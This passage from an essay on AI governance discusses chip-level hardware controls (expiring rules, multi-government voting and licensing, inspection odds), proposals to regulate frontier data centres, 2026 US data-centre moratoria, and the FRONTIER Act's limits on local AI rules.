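Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a valid set would lock. If renewal needed every signature, any one government could shut down the whole industry by doing nothing. A government that had secretly broken the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and leave its rivals' chips locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller share of the governments, such as a majority, renew the existing rules. They also consider keeping each government's power to shut everything down, on the grounds that AI development could affect all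 of humanity and should need broad consent.

The chips could instead require k of n votes to accept new rules. If seven votes out of ten were required, a country or bloc would need four votes to block a rule. The paper's formula for this number, n − k, gives three, which is one too few. Powerful countries would probably insist on having enough votes to block rules on their own, because they would fear that the others would write rules against them.

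A single government could use a simpler system, in which each chip needs a licence that the government can decline to renew. Or a chip could lock unless it could prove it was near an approved server. Either would help against smuggling, but the licence would also let a government switch off a critic's computers. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree to disable a chip. This protects the critic, but it again allows one lenient authority to keep a chip running.

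Hardware controls also have limits. A chip often can't detect whether a job is dangerous, because that depends on how someone uses the result. Chips without the extra processor would remain in use for years. If inspectors took apart one in every thousand new chips, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, but only a 0.1 percent chance of finding a single tampered chip. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to extract a model's weights. Hardware controls therefore seem better suited to stopping a huge unauthorised training run than to keeping a finished model from leaking.

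### Refusing the data centre

If models are too easy to move, governments could try to control the data centres and chips used to train them. Belfield argues that frontier training depends on huge, visible and expensive data centres, filled with chips from a very concentrated industry. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each product under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as a city of a million people. A regulator could approve such a run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches. Belfield accepts that his argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to get the same results with less computing.

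American states and towns have started to refuse data centres, mostly for reasons other than controlling AI. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York announced a pause of up to a year on large new data centres to protect the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide temporary ban on new data centers* reported that state officials will use the time to write guidelines. The order withholds new environmental permits but lets existing sites keep running. Park's *New York Becomes First State to Ban New Data Centers* (2026) reported that a separate and possibly stricter bill was awaiting Hochul's signature.

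Local governments had acted earlier. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year pause in August 2025, and Madison, Wisconsin, did so in January 2026. *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (Brown, 2026) described vocal opposition at local meetings and in state capitols across the country.

The obvious objection to using these vetoes as a check on AI is that they depend on a building's electricity use and noise, not on how dangerous a model is. A town might reject a loud building that runs payroll software but approve a quiet one that trains a model capable of attacking power grids. The council usually couldn't examine the model because it wouldn't exist yet, and an owner could later switch from payroll to training without a new building permit.

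A ban on building data centres would, to some extent, slow AI development and give everyone more time to improve the tests, whatever the motive for the ban. But a company that needs only one enormous site for training could probably find a willing host, in another country if necessary, while a company that wants dozens of sites to serve its customers would suffer badly. Existing data centres could also keep training new models throughout the ban.

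Attaching conditions to permits is a more promising reply. A government could allow a large data centre only if the owner protected stored model weights from theft, reported very large training runs and kept a way to stop them. The owner would have a strong reason to agree, because it can't easily move a building that has its own power lines. A national regulator is better placed than a town council to write and check these conditions.

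Local vetoes can be worth having even if they don't reduce AI risk. People who live beside a data centre have to put up with the noise and may pay more for electricity, so they have the same sort of claim to a say as the residents of Eurajoki had over nuclear waste. But they have no special claim to decide about cyberattacks or engineered viruses, which could harm people anywhere.

The FRONTIER Act would write a similar division into law. States and towns could not require developers to get a certificate or other approval before training or releasing a model if the requirement is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. General laws that don't target AI developers would still apply. A town could probably still reject a data centre over noise, but not over what a model running there might do.
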